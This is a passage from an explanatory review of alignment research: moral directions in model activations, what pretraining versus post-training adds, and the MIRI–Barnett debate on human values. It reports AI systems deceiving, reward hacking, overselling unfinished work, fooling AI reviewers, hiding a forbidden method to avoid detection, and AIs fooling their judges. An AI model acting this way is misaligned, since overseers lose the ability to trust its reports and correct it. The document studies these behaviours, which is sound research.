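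In the smallest model, OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26. It would be close to 1 if the model had only one general signal for morality, and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. Six directions for non-moral properties, built in the same way, averaged 0.013. The moral directions are therefore mostly distinct, but they share something that the non-moral ones don't.

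The moral directions may have something other than morality in common. Care, fairness and loyalty are more closely related than the six controls, which were sentiment, formality, grammar, tense, number and topic. Six emotions or six sports would be a fairer comparison, because their directions might also have much in common. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate morality from emotion.

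A further control shows that probes look more alike when they share comparison text, because the same baseline is subtracted from each. When the six non-moral probes all used the same neutral sentences instead of matched pairs, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure.

Because Ai2 publishes snapshots of its models from early in training, Reblitz-Richardson could follow how the structure developed:

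| Training step | Average cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

At step 0 the network is random and the probes do no better than chance, so their later success must reflect something the model learned from text. The model learned it quickly and without post-training, which makes this the clearest result on the test of base models. The distinctions may be shallow, though, because in the finished model the probes already did well at the first layer, where the activations have had little processing. Individual words may be enough to tell a moral sentence from its neutral partner.

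Each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on new samples of the same sentences, the directions in the middle and late layers stayed similar, with an average cosine above 0.8. Different sentences gave much less agreement. For the same foundation, directions from 30 published psychological vignettes and directions from the machine-written pairs had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within the machine-written set, calculated in the same way, had an average cosine of 0.41. By this measure, the care direction in one dataset is closer to the fairness direction in that dataset than to the care direction in the other. The vignette directions are very noisy because there are only five vignettes per foundation, and a common baseline raises the 0.41 figure. Even so, the result is only weak support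 for a stable direction that represents care in general.

Dilemmas had their own directions. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. On average, the directions for the two conflicting foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for two unrelated foundations. Most of the rest may come from the style of the text, since the dilemmas were short narratives and the other sentences were plain statements.

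### Do models group the foundations as people do?

If the activations followed Moral Foundations Theory, the directions for care, fairness and liberty would be closer to one another than to those for loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this in any layer of any model. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. Both involve protecting something, so they may occur in similar text.

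The test could not have confirmed the theory, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. The predicted division would fit best by chance one time in ten, which is above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty. In OLMo-2 1B, it never ranked higher than fourth of the ten, which is mild evidence against the grouping but doesn't rule out a small effect.

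Yu and colleagues found support for the grouping when their steering experiments reproduced the link between the binding foundations and conservative politics that psychologists have found in people. This is compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's result, because Reblitz-Richardson compared the angles between directions, while Yu and colleagues looked at how steering along a direction changed the models' answers. The directions for loyalty and sanctity could be far apart and still lead to the same political answers.

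A conservative persona may also explain the political shift more simply than a structured set of values would. In American text, writers who appeal to sanctity often appeal to authority and loyalty too, and many of them are conservative. If a model represents kinds of writer, steering it with a vector for any of these concerns could push it towards the same conservative persona, changing its answers on all three. Yu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models adapt their moral reasons to the apparent identity of the user. To tell a value from a persona, researchers could steer along the direction for sanctity and check whether answers about loyalty and taxes stay the same.

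## What pretraining supplies and what later training adds, 2022–2026

Post-training clearly changes how a model behaves, but it is less clear how much it adds. It narrowed the range of survey answers one OpenAI model gave and altered the moral directions inside several open models. Some researchers think a base model already has almost all the skills of the assistant built from it, and that later training mostly makes those skills easier to use. Others make a similar claim about the assistant's character.

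### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors helped write good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these answers by next-token prediction. The contractors then ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 so that its answers scored well with the reward model.

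Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. They chose the full-size InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt contained examples of good answers. If the models were equally good, contractors would choose each 50% of the time, so prompting alone closed a fair part of the gap.

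InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI suggested that this training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could teach little that was new. InstructGPT also followed instructions about code and in languages other than English, though these were rare in its later training, and GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting. These results are stronger evidence than the compute figure, since a short period of training can change behaviour a great deal.

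InstructGPT learned the preferences of a particular group of contractors. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Above all, they taught the model to follow instructions. When told to write maximally biased text, InstructGPT produced more toxic output than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) went further than OpenAI in *LIMA*. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training.

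Researchers made a model called LIMA by training Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with good answers. Three quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 65% of the time against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

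LIMA's result is impressive for so little data, but crowd workers still preferred GPT-4's answers 57% of the time. Most of the prompts also asked for things like advice, explanations or stories, where a fluent, well-organized answer is easy to like. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested what happens when answers can be wrong. They trained one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of new problems right, and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%.

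Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' errors by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. This is a fair criticism of the thousand-example claim, but the results don't show whether the extra examples taught the models to reason or made them use more reliably what they had already learned.

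### Measuring how much is missing

One way to make the dispute more exact is to ask how much information someone has to add to a base model before it does a task well. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and performs that well:

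C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any working program gives an upper bound on it.

On school mathematics problems, none of three base models scored above 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest of them, OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter version scored no higher than 1.1% with any program tried. After pretraining, it reached 67.6% with the best program, which was about 5 million bits long. After post-training, extending the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training may have reduced the required length partly because its data included the practice problems that come with the test.

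On this evidence, pretraining makes good performance possible, and post-training lets a shorter program reach it. But the definition counts only the program's length, not its running time. A few lines of code could generate endless arithmetic problems, reward correct answers and train a model for months, and everything the model learned would count as superficial.

### Many attempts at the same problem

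Training of roughly that kind produced the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The model writes out a solution, a program checks the final answer, and training makes solutions with correct answers more probable. To find out whether this teaches new skills, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after it using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

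pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at one but stops it from ever solving the other.

| Model | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Judged on one attempt, the trained model is four times as good. Given 256 attempts, the untrained one solves twice as many problems.

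Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. It appeared on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

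A model given hundreds of attempts might reach a correct number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems in a school mathematics test. The base model had reached the correct answer to 25 of these at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. Programs are even harder to get right by guessing, because they have to pass a whole set of tests. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to solutions written by a model trained from it, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised scores however many attempts were allowed, so it did seem to add new methods.

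The programming and image tests started from models that had already been through some post-training, so only the mathematics results compare true base models with trained ones. The meaning of success at large k is also debatable. Someone who can't check the answers gets little from a model that is right once in 200 attempts. Improvements on each step of a long task can also together make possible something the base model could never do in practice, as with long answers that count only if every token is right.

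### Longer training

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strong claim that no post-training can bring out an ability that pretraining didn't supply, so pretraining sets the ceiling on a model's performance. This can't be true of reinforcement learning in general, because networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against themselves from a random start. But even a random Go player wins about half its games against another random player, so it always has some successes to learn from. A language model that never solves a certain kind of problem gets no reward for it, and so has nothing to learn from.

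Some later results suggest that longer and more varied training can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that follows a planned sequence of problems.

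Failing every attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a 97% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The NVIDIA model had also trained on solutions from a stronger model before the experiment began, so the result is weaker evidence about base models than it first appears. Still, if training turns a success rate too small to measure into a high one, the difference between a new ability and a hidden one matters little in practice.

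### Why rewards can work where prediction fails

Worked solutions are rare on the web compared with bare answers. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, used a simple task to show why that matters. A network must multiply a list of 1s and −1s. Most training sequences give the list and then the product. A minority also give the running product after each number, so for the list 1, −1, −1, 1 they continue with 1, −1, 1, 1.

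Each running product takes one easy multiplication, so the network soon learns to write these long answers correctly. Learning to compute the product of 50 numbers in a single step is extremely hard, so its short answers are guesses, which are right half the time. If a quarter of the training sequences are long, the network writes a long answer a quarter of the time and is right 62.5% of the time overall (25% plus half of 75%).

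Users often run a model by taking the most probable token at each step, but this model then does no better than chance. A long answer begins by repeating the first number, and half of the short answers are that same number. When a quarter of the answers are long, the model gives a weight of 0.25 to continuing after this number and 0.375 to stopping, so it stops. If p is the share of long answers, the model continues only when p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same threshold in experiments with transformers and proved it for a simpler kind of network.

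Reinforcement learning shifts this balance quickly. All of the long answers earn a reward but only half of the short ones do, so each time the network retrains on its own rewarded answers, the odds of a long answer double. The first round raises the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which makes 40% of answers long and is already over the threshold. With lists of 50 numbers, transformers that were still no better than chance after about 10 million training sequences reached 100% accuracy soon after the switch to rewards, and their answers grew from 1 token to 50.

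The theory fits what Yue and colleagues observed, since the network already had the right method and used it in a quarter of its attempts. It also shows how much can depend on choosing that method reliably. But it assumes that correct worked solutions appear in the pretraining text and aren't extremely rare, so it doesn't explain how a model could learn a method that nobody has written down.

### Selecting a character

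In 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed the persona selection model, an account of character that resembles the "unlocking" account of skill and extends the simulator view to assistants. They argue that post-training makes the assistant, one of the many characters a base model can produce, far more probable than the rest and fills in its details. On this view, one should predict a chatbot's behavior by asking what that character would do.

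On this account, every example in post-training is evidence about who the assistant is. This could explain a result that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. When the training prompts asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, the effect almost disappeared. The code was equally insecure in both cases, but only someone with bad intentions or very low standards would give it to a user who hadn't asked for it without mentioning the holes.

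Almost any behaviour fits some character after the fact, so the account is useful only if it rules something out. It would count against the account if the effects of narrow training spread to other behaviour in ways unrelated to which traits go together in people or in fiction. The account might well fail for reinforcement learning too, because rewards favour whatever scores well, and a long run might produce habits that no character in the training text would have. The account also implies that an assistant's behaviour should depend on what its pretraining text says about AI systems, and researchers have now tested this directly.

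### Changing what the text says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, roughly 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to replace them. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text with about 1% machine-written documents added, including mock news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one model's added documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations chose to do the wrong thing, and in the other's they chose the right one.

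The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either follow its developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and recorded how often it picked the bad action. The machine-written documents covered about two thirds of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the rest to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

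| Text about AI | Bad action, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad action, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without text about AI in such situations learns little about what is at stake, whereas many of the added documents show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it.

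All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When further instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the one pretrained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The pretraining text therefore affected the finished assistant, as the persona account predicts. But the model pretrained on extra stories of bad behaviour ended up behaving better than the one with ordinary text, which a simple version of that account would not predict. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of behaving badly.

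These small models answered questions with two options, where guessing gives 50%. The model trained on ordinary text scored 45%, which may reflect confusion more than any inclination to misbehave. Because each covered scenario had about 2,800 documents showing the right choice, the drop from 40% to 6% on the other scenarios is better evidence, although the same language model wrote all the questions and the good options may share a recognizable style. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and did not include the reinforcement learning on reasoning that developers now commonly use. Training on the good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points and did not protect models from the kind of effect that Betley and colleagues found.

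### Midtraining and drift

Developers would not have to repeat pretraining to use this method. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training, the finished assistant chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. Stories of bad behaviour did more lasting harm when added late than when spread throughout pretraining. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) applies the idea by training a model, before post-training, on text about the document in which its developer sets out how it should behave.

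What a model learns early may also be harder to remove. In 2025, Jiaming Ji and colleagues compared language models to springs. They trained models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. The more positive reviews a model had seen, the faster it turned negative, and the change slowed as it approached its pretrained behaviour. They suggest that this happens because pretraining uses far more text than later stages, so further training disturbs the effects of post-training first. Tice and colleagues, for example, trained their models on 550 billion tokens in base training and about 4 billion tokens of sample conversations. Ji and colleagues also found that the pull towards pretrained behaviour was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

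An assistant doesn't drift back by itself, since its weights change only when someone trains it further. The pull also isn't always strong enough to preserve what pretraining taught. The model with good examples chose the bad action slightly more often after post-training than before it. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in their post-training data were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests and had little to do with deception or seeking power.

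## Whether knowing human values makes alignment easier, 2007–2026

Language models learn a good deal about what people approve of. How much this helps with alignment depends on why people expected alignment to be hard. The main arguments predate modern language models, and the two sides still disagree about how to interpret the early arguments.

### A wish that leaves something out

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagined a device that makes the outcomes you choose more likely by resetting time when it gets others. In his example, your mother is inside a burning building and you can't reach her. The device doesn't understand English, so you set it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the centre of the building. It gets such an outcome when the gas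 main explodes and throws her body into the air.

The explosion was unlikely, but it scored well. Suppose a rescue starts out 1,000 times as likely as an explosion, but the device resets time after 99.9999% of rescues and only 90% of explosions, because an explosion moves her further. The explosion then ends up 100 times as likely as the rescue.

Ruling out explosions doesn't help much, because she could fall from a window and break her neck. You want her alive, unhurt and not traumatized. You would probably give up the family dog to save her, but not a stranger. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He measured the size of a morality by the length of the shortest description that would reproduce all your judgments. That length is finite, but he argued that it is large because people value many things that don't reduce to a single one such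 as happiness. This claim became known as the complexity of value.

The story shows how a goal can go wrong when someone writes it as a short physical description. It doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn the long description from text. In a note he added in 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people citing the essay as a prediction that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand human values. He says the essay is about how much has to go into an AI's goals.

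### Knowing what someone meant

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that a superintelligent machine would know what people wanted. If it took "maximize human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip, he thought, it would be too confused about the world to be dangerous. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that the machine could understand exactly what its programmers meant and still not care. It would pursue the goal they gave it, even if they had meant to give it a different one.

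Bensinger argued that if programmers wanted a machine to adopt better goals once it was clever enough to understand them, they would have to write that instruction too. They would have to write it before they or the machine could define "better" precisely, and without help from the superintelligence, which wouldn't exist yet.

Bensinger's answer assumes that programmers set a system's goal before it understands what people mean. Language models learn what people mean first, so developers can draw on that knowledge when shaping a model's behaviour. This removes the timing problem, but a system could still know what people want and do something else.

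Much of the later argument mixes up three problems:

| Problem | What a solution would provide |
|---|---|
| Understanding values | A system that can predict how people would judge an outcome |
| Specifying values | A usable ranking of outcomes that people could give a machine as its goal |
| Acting on values | A system whose choices follow that ranking, even when nobody is checking |

### Wentworth's route to alignment by default

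In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth estimated a chance of about 10% that ordinary deep learning would produce an aligned AI without any special method.

He began with an extreme case, a perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, including their moral choices. Their values would be somewhere in the simulation, but nobody could say where. So a model can predict very well without giving anyone a goal to use, because someone still has to find where in the model the values are.

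Real networks can't track every molecule, so they have to summarize. The concept "tree" leaves out the position of each cell and keeps the information relevant to things further away. Wentworth calls such a summary a natural abstraction. Networks trained only to predict often have a single unit or direction for trees, across many designs and datasets. He argued that "human" is a summary of the same kind, and that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values.

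The moral directions researchers have since found in base models fit this prediction, but they are too crude to confirm it. Values may also be a harder case than trees. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a later essay about this disagreement, expects an AI's concepts to match human ones to some extent for "the purely predictive aspects of the natural world". Trees clearly belong in that category, but it is less clear that values do, since nobody can observe what people would want after long reflection.

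Wentworth next considers training the network further on data about what people want, such as ratings. If the network already has a simple representation of human values, using it is an easy way to predict the ratings. With luck, the network learns to do this, and the system pursues what people value.

### When ratings fit better than values

Ratings measure what raters approve of, which is only a proxy for what people value. Raters may prefer a confident wrong answer or miss a mistake they have no time to check. A network that learns to predict raters' judgments, including their mistakes, will fit the data better than one that uses the true values.

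Wentworth's hope was that the data might be too noisy to reveal the difference. Suppose the network's concept of human values is simpler than its concept of what raters approve of by 10 bits, which favours values by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that the two concepts disagree about 1% of the rated answers, and that raters make random errors at a rate e. Each disagreement then shifts the logarithm of the odds towards approval by an average of

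(1 − 2e) · ln((1 − e)/e)

The table shows roughly how much data it takes to use up the head start.

| Random errors by raters | Disagreements needed | Rated answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 400 |
| 30% | 20 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 85 | 8,500 |

The difference takes longer to show when the ratings are noisier. But the data also has to be good enough to favour human values over everything else the network could learn. It therefore has to fall within a window, which Wentworth warned may not exist. The 33,000 ranked prompts behind InstructGPT would be too many in all three rows. Evidence affects real training less neatly than it does in this example, so the numbers are a guide only to the direction of the effect.

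If the network has a simple representation of human values, Wentworth put the chance that training hits the window at 10% to 20%. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it has one gives 7% to 14%, in line with his overall estimate. He halved that estimate for the long run, because people would have to rely on the first aligned system to help design its successors without being sure it was aligned.

He thought deception was the most likely way to fail, and it need not be deliberate. If developers try many training methods and keep the systems that seem to behave well, they select for the appearance of good behavior, which is the same proxy problem with developers as the raters.

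### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make people at MIRI more optimistic about one part of alignment. He explicitly denied claiming that MIRI had expected AI systems to be unable to understand human values, though many readers took him to mean this. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Barnett's argument was about specification, which here means providing a function that takes a description of any outcome and judges how good it is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. A system that understands human values might still not provide this function, because it might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 answers in words that people can read and check. Barnett expected later models, which could also process images and other data, to serve as an adequate function of this kind. Getting an AI to pursue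 outcomes that the function rates highly would be a separate problem.

Barnett also argued that MIRI had presented specification as hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, another leading figure at MIRI, discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse has an enchanted broom fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, because Mickey's instruction left out most of what he cared about. Soares said the critical work was both learning the right objective and connecting it to the part of the system that chooses actions. A year earlier, he had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. Barnett concluded that learning the objective had turned out easier than Soares expected, because GPT-4 usually does what a user means by a request.

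For everyday cases, Barnett was largely right about GPT-4. His claim is weaker where people disagree, because survey evidence shows that models often misjudge how opinions divide. A bigger worry is whether such a function would stay accurate when a powerful system searches for the outcome with the highest score. One of the small ETHICS models preferred everyone's death to a car accident. Modern models would rarely make that mistake, but a search for high scores also favors any outcomes that the model has mistakenly scored too high.

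### Predicting values and having them

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. He had always thought it much harder to get a value into a system's preferences than into its predictions. Better predictions, he wrote, help only as smoother ball bearings would help someone building a perpetual motion machine. He thinks the complexity of value matters because it increases how much has to get into the preferences.

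Bensinger argued that preferences should be harder to instil than accurate beliefs. A system that reasons badly about people will probably reason badly about chemistry too, so training on almost any difficult task pushes it towards accurate beliefs. But caring less about people needn't make it any worse at chemistry. Others in the discussion objected that developers choose what to train on. If half of the training examples reward decent behaviour, they argued, the system gets corrected for bad behaviour just as it does for false beliefs.

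Bensinger answered with the example of a system that developers train to make as many diamonds as possible. The system might instead want to calculate the digits of pi, and believe that making diamonds now is the best way to be able to do so later. It would behave just like a system that wants diamonds, so training would have nothing to correct. He is right that training can't separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour. But this doesn't make the unwanted goal more likely than the intended one. Which goal is more likely depends on what networks tend to learn.

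*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that trained networks will tend to care about things that correlated with the training signal "in weird and specific ways", rather than the intended goal. It compares training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them wanting ice cream, and wanting it frozen rather than melted. The comparison has a weakness, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to attach a desire to, whereas a language model has concepts of kindness and honesty before anyone trains it to be an assistant. But the model also has a concept of what pleases a rater and could learn to pursue that instead, so the prediction may be right even if the comparison is wrong.

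Another participant in the 2023 discussion put this in terms of relative complexity. In the example with the ratings, human values had a 10-bit advantage. If raters' approval is the simpler concept, approval has the advantage instead. Suppose a model that knows little needs 500 bits to pick out human values and 490 to pick out approval, while a better-informed model might need only 30 and 20. Both goals are now much easier to specify, but the 10-bit gap still favours approval by about 1,000 to 1. More knowledge makes a good goal more likely only if it helps that goal more than the alternatives, and nobody has measured whether it does.

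### Ordinary and idealized values

One commenter pointed out that Barnett and his critics also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the judgments people give when asked, while MIRI often meant what people would conclude after much more thought. Yudkowsky's version of MIRI's idea, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had time to work through their disagreements. Asking GPT-4 or a random person gives you the ordinary judgments, but the idealized ones might require new moral ideas that nobody has written down.

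Soares's reply depended on this difference. He thought the hard part of specification had always been finding a goal that would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it with all its power, rather than knowing that you should call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He didn't think ordinary people could state such a goal directly, so he didn't think a model that matches them could either.

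Soares allowed that careful people might do it indirectly, by pointing the system at their own process of reflection. But he thought pointing it at a language model's picture of people would probably turn out much worse, because small errors in how the modeled people reflect would grow into large differences in what they end up wanting. He proposed testing a model's moral thinking by training it only on text from before 1990 and asking what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. Passing would be only modest evidence of the ability he had in mind, and he still thought most of the difficulty of alignment lay in getting an AI to aim at anything at all.

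Barnett thought this standard was too high, and different from the one in MIRI's earlier writing. The 2007 essay describes the ordinary judgments you would make about your mother's rescue. Yudkowsky had also recommended building an AI for limited tasks first, such as curing cancer without killing patients, and MIRI's material from around 2015 described even such instructions as difficult to specify. On limited tasks, Barnett has the stronger argument. GPT-4 was a real advance in getting a machine to infer what a request leaves unsaid, and MIRI's researchers acknowledged they hadn't expected such language skills so early.

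Yudkowsky, though, wanted a first superintelligence to be corrigible, which means accepting correction from people, and to have little effect beyond its task, rather than to follow everyday morality. He argued that the training text lacks these values because people don't have them. Another commenter replied that people do write about them, and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of doing what certain people say. A model could learn the idea of corrigibility from such text, but the text contains few examples of anyone who lives by it.

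### Connecting a judgment to a goal

The argument resumed in 2024, after Yudkowsky added his note to the 2007 essay. Barnett now restated his point in terms of complexity. He argued that human values may need a very long description, but if a model can already judge outcomes, the instruction "maximize this model's judgment" is short, so the AI would only have to care about something simple.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI's goals. The function has to exist as something physical, such as a person who presses a button when the AI does well. An AI that wants the button pressed might drug the person or build a robot to press it. If a language model presses the button, the AI might look for inputs that fool the model. In 2023, one of the critics had made the related point that the instruction "Phone a stranger and ask what's good" is also short, and nobody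 thinks it solves alignment. Someone replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the AI and follow every step of its reasoning.

Barnett accepted that an AI might try to fool its judge, but he expected people to stay in control because checking a plan is usually easier than making one, and people can use other software to help. Whether they can stay in control is probably the most important disagreement, and it concerns supervision more than knowledge of values. Barnett's short instruction is useful if judges can reliably check the work of systems more capable than themselves; otherwise, the system learns to satisfy the judge instead.

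The complexity of value mattered less to the dispute than its prominence suggests. Another participant noted that a goal that takes N bits to describe has about one chance in 2ᴺ of turning up by luck. Even a simple goal of 50 bits would have about one chance in a quadrillion, so luck would fail whether or not human values are complex. But developers don't rely on luck, and they routinely train networks to compute very complicated functions. It is still unclear whether they can make a particular function govern what a system does.

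### The optimistic case since GPT-4

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that evidence from language models has gone against the pessimists. He thinks models learn during pretraining what is good and bad, and that later training easily pushes them towards the good. He expects each aligned model to help supervise the next. He says he isn't fully convinced, and he invites readers to attack the argument.

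As part of his argument, Garriga-Alonso reinterprets experiments that seemed to show deception. In one, by the research group Apollo, a model playing a trading agent makes an illegal trade under pressure from its managers. He thinks the model guessed that the managers wanted the trade. Such behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions strongly discouraged it, and occurred nearly every time when they strongly encouraged it. He also cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who cut lying from 25% to 5% by using a lie detector based on a model's activations to set the rewards in training.

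His evidence on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, is harder to reconcile with his conclusion. He says models do this less than he expected, but that they know it is wrong while they do it and admit it when asked. That is good evidence that they understand the rule, but it also shows them breaking a rule they understand, the possibility Bensinger described in 2013.

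Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an essay with nearly the same title as Wentworth's, argues on more philosophical grounds that a model can't learn to predict human text without learning the norms behind it, because people write to promise, accuse, excuse and justify. The essay calls the result a "normative prior" and argues that post-training selects from this prior more than it adds to it. It cites a 2026 study in which base models outperformed post-trained ones by nearly ten to one at predicting people's choices in repeated strategic games. Post-trained models did better in single-round games.

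The essay acknowledges that critics now point to failures in everyday use. Models oversell unfinished work, cheat on tasks that are hard to check, avoid testing their own results, and write reports that fool AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for example, sometimes got an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The essay compares such behavior to that of overworked employees and says that models "inherit all of us", including our habit of cutting corners. It suggests similar remedies, such as clearer instructions and better review.

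This is a plausible explanation of the behaviour, but it weakens the claim that alignment comes by default. If pretraining teaches a model both to be honest and how to deceive, something else has to determine which it does. People also seek power, and familiar human faults can be dangerous in a system with great power. Cosmos Institute says it would count against its view if base models showed no human-like tendencies that vary with the prompt, or if developers could align a system just as easily without any human data. Those findings would test whether pretraining contributes to alignment, but not whether it contributes enough. The experiments in which Tice and colleagues changed what pretraining text said about AI already suggest that it does contribute.

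### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

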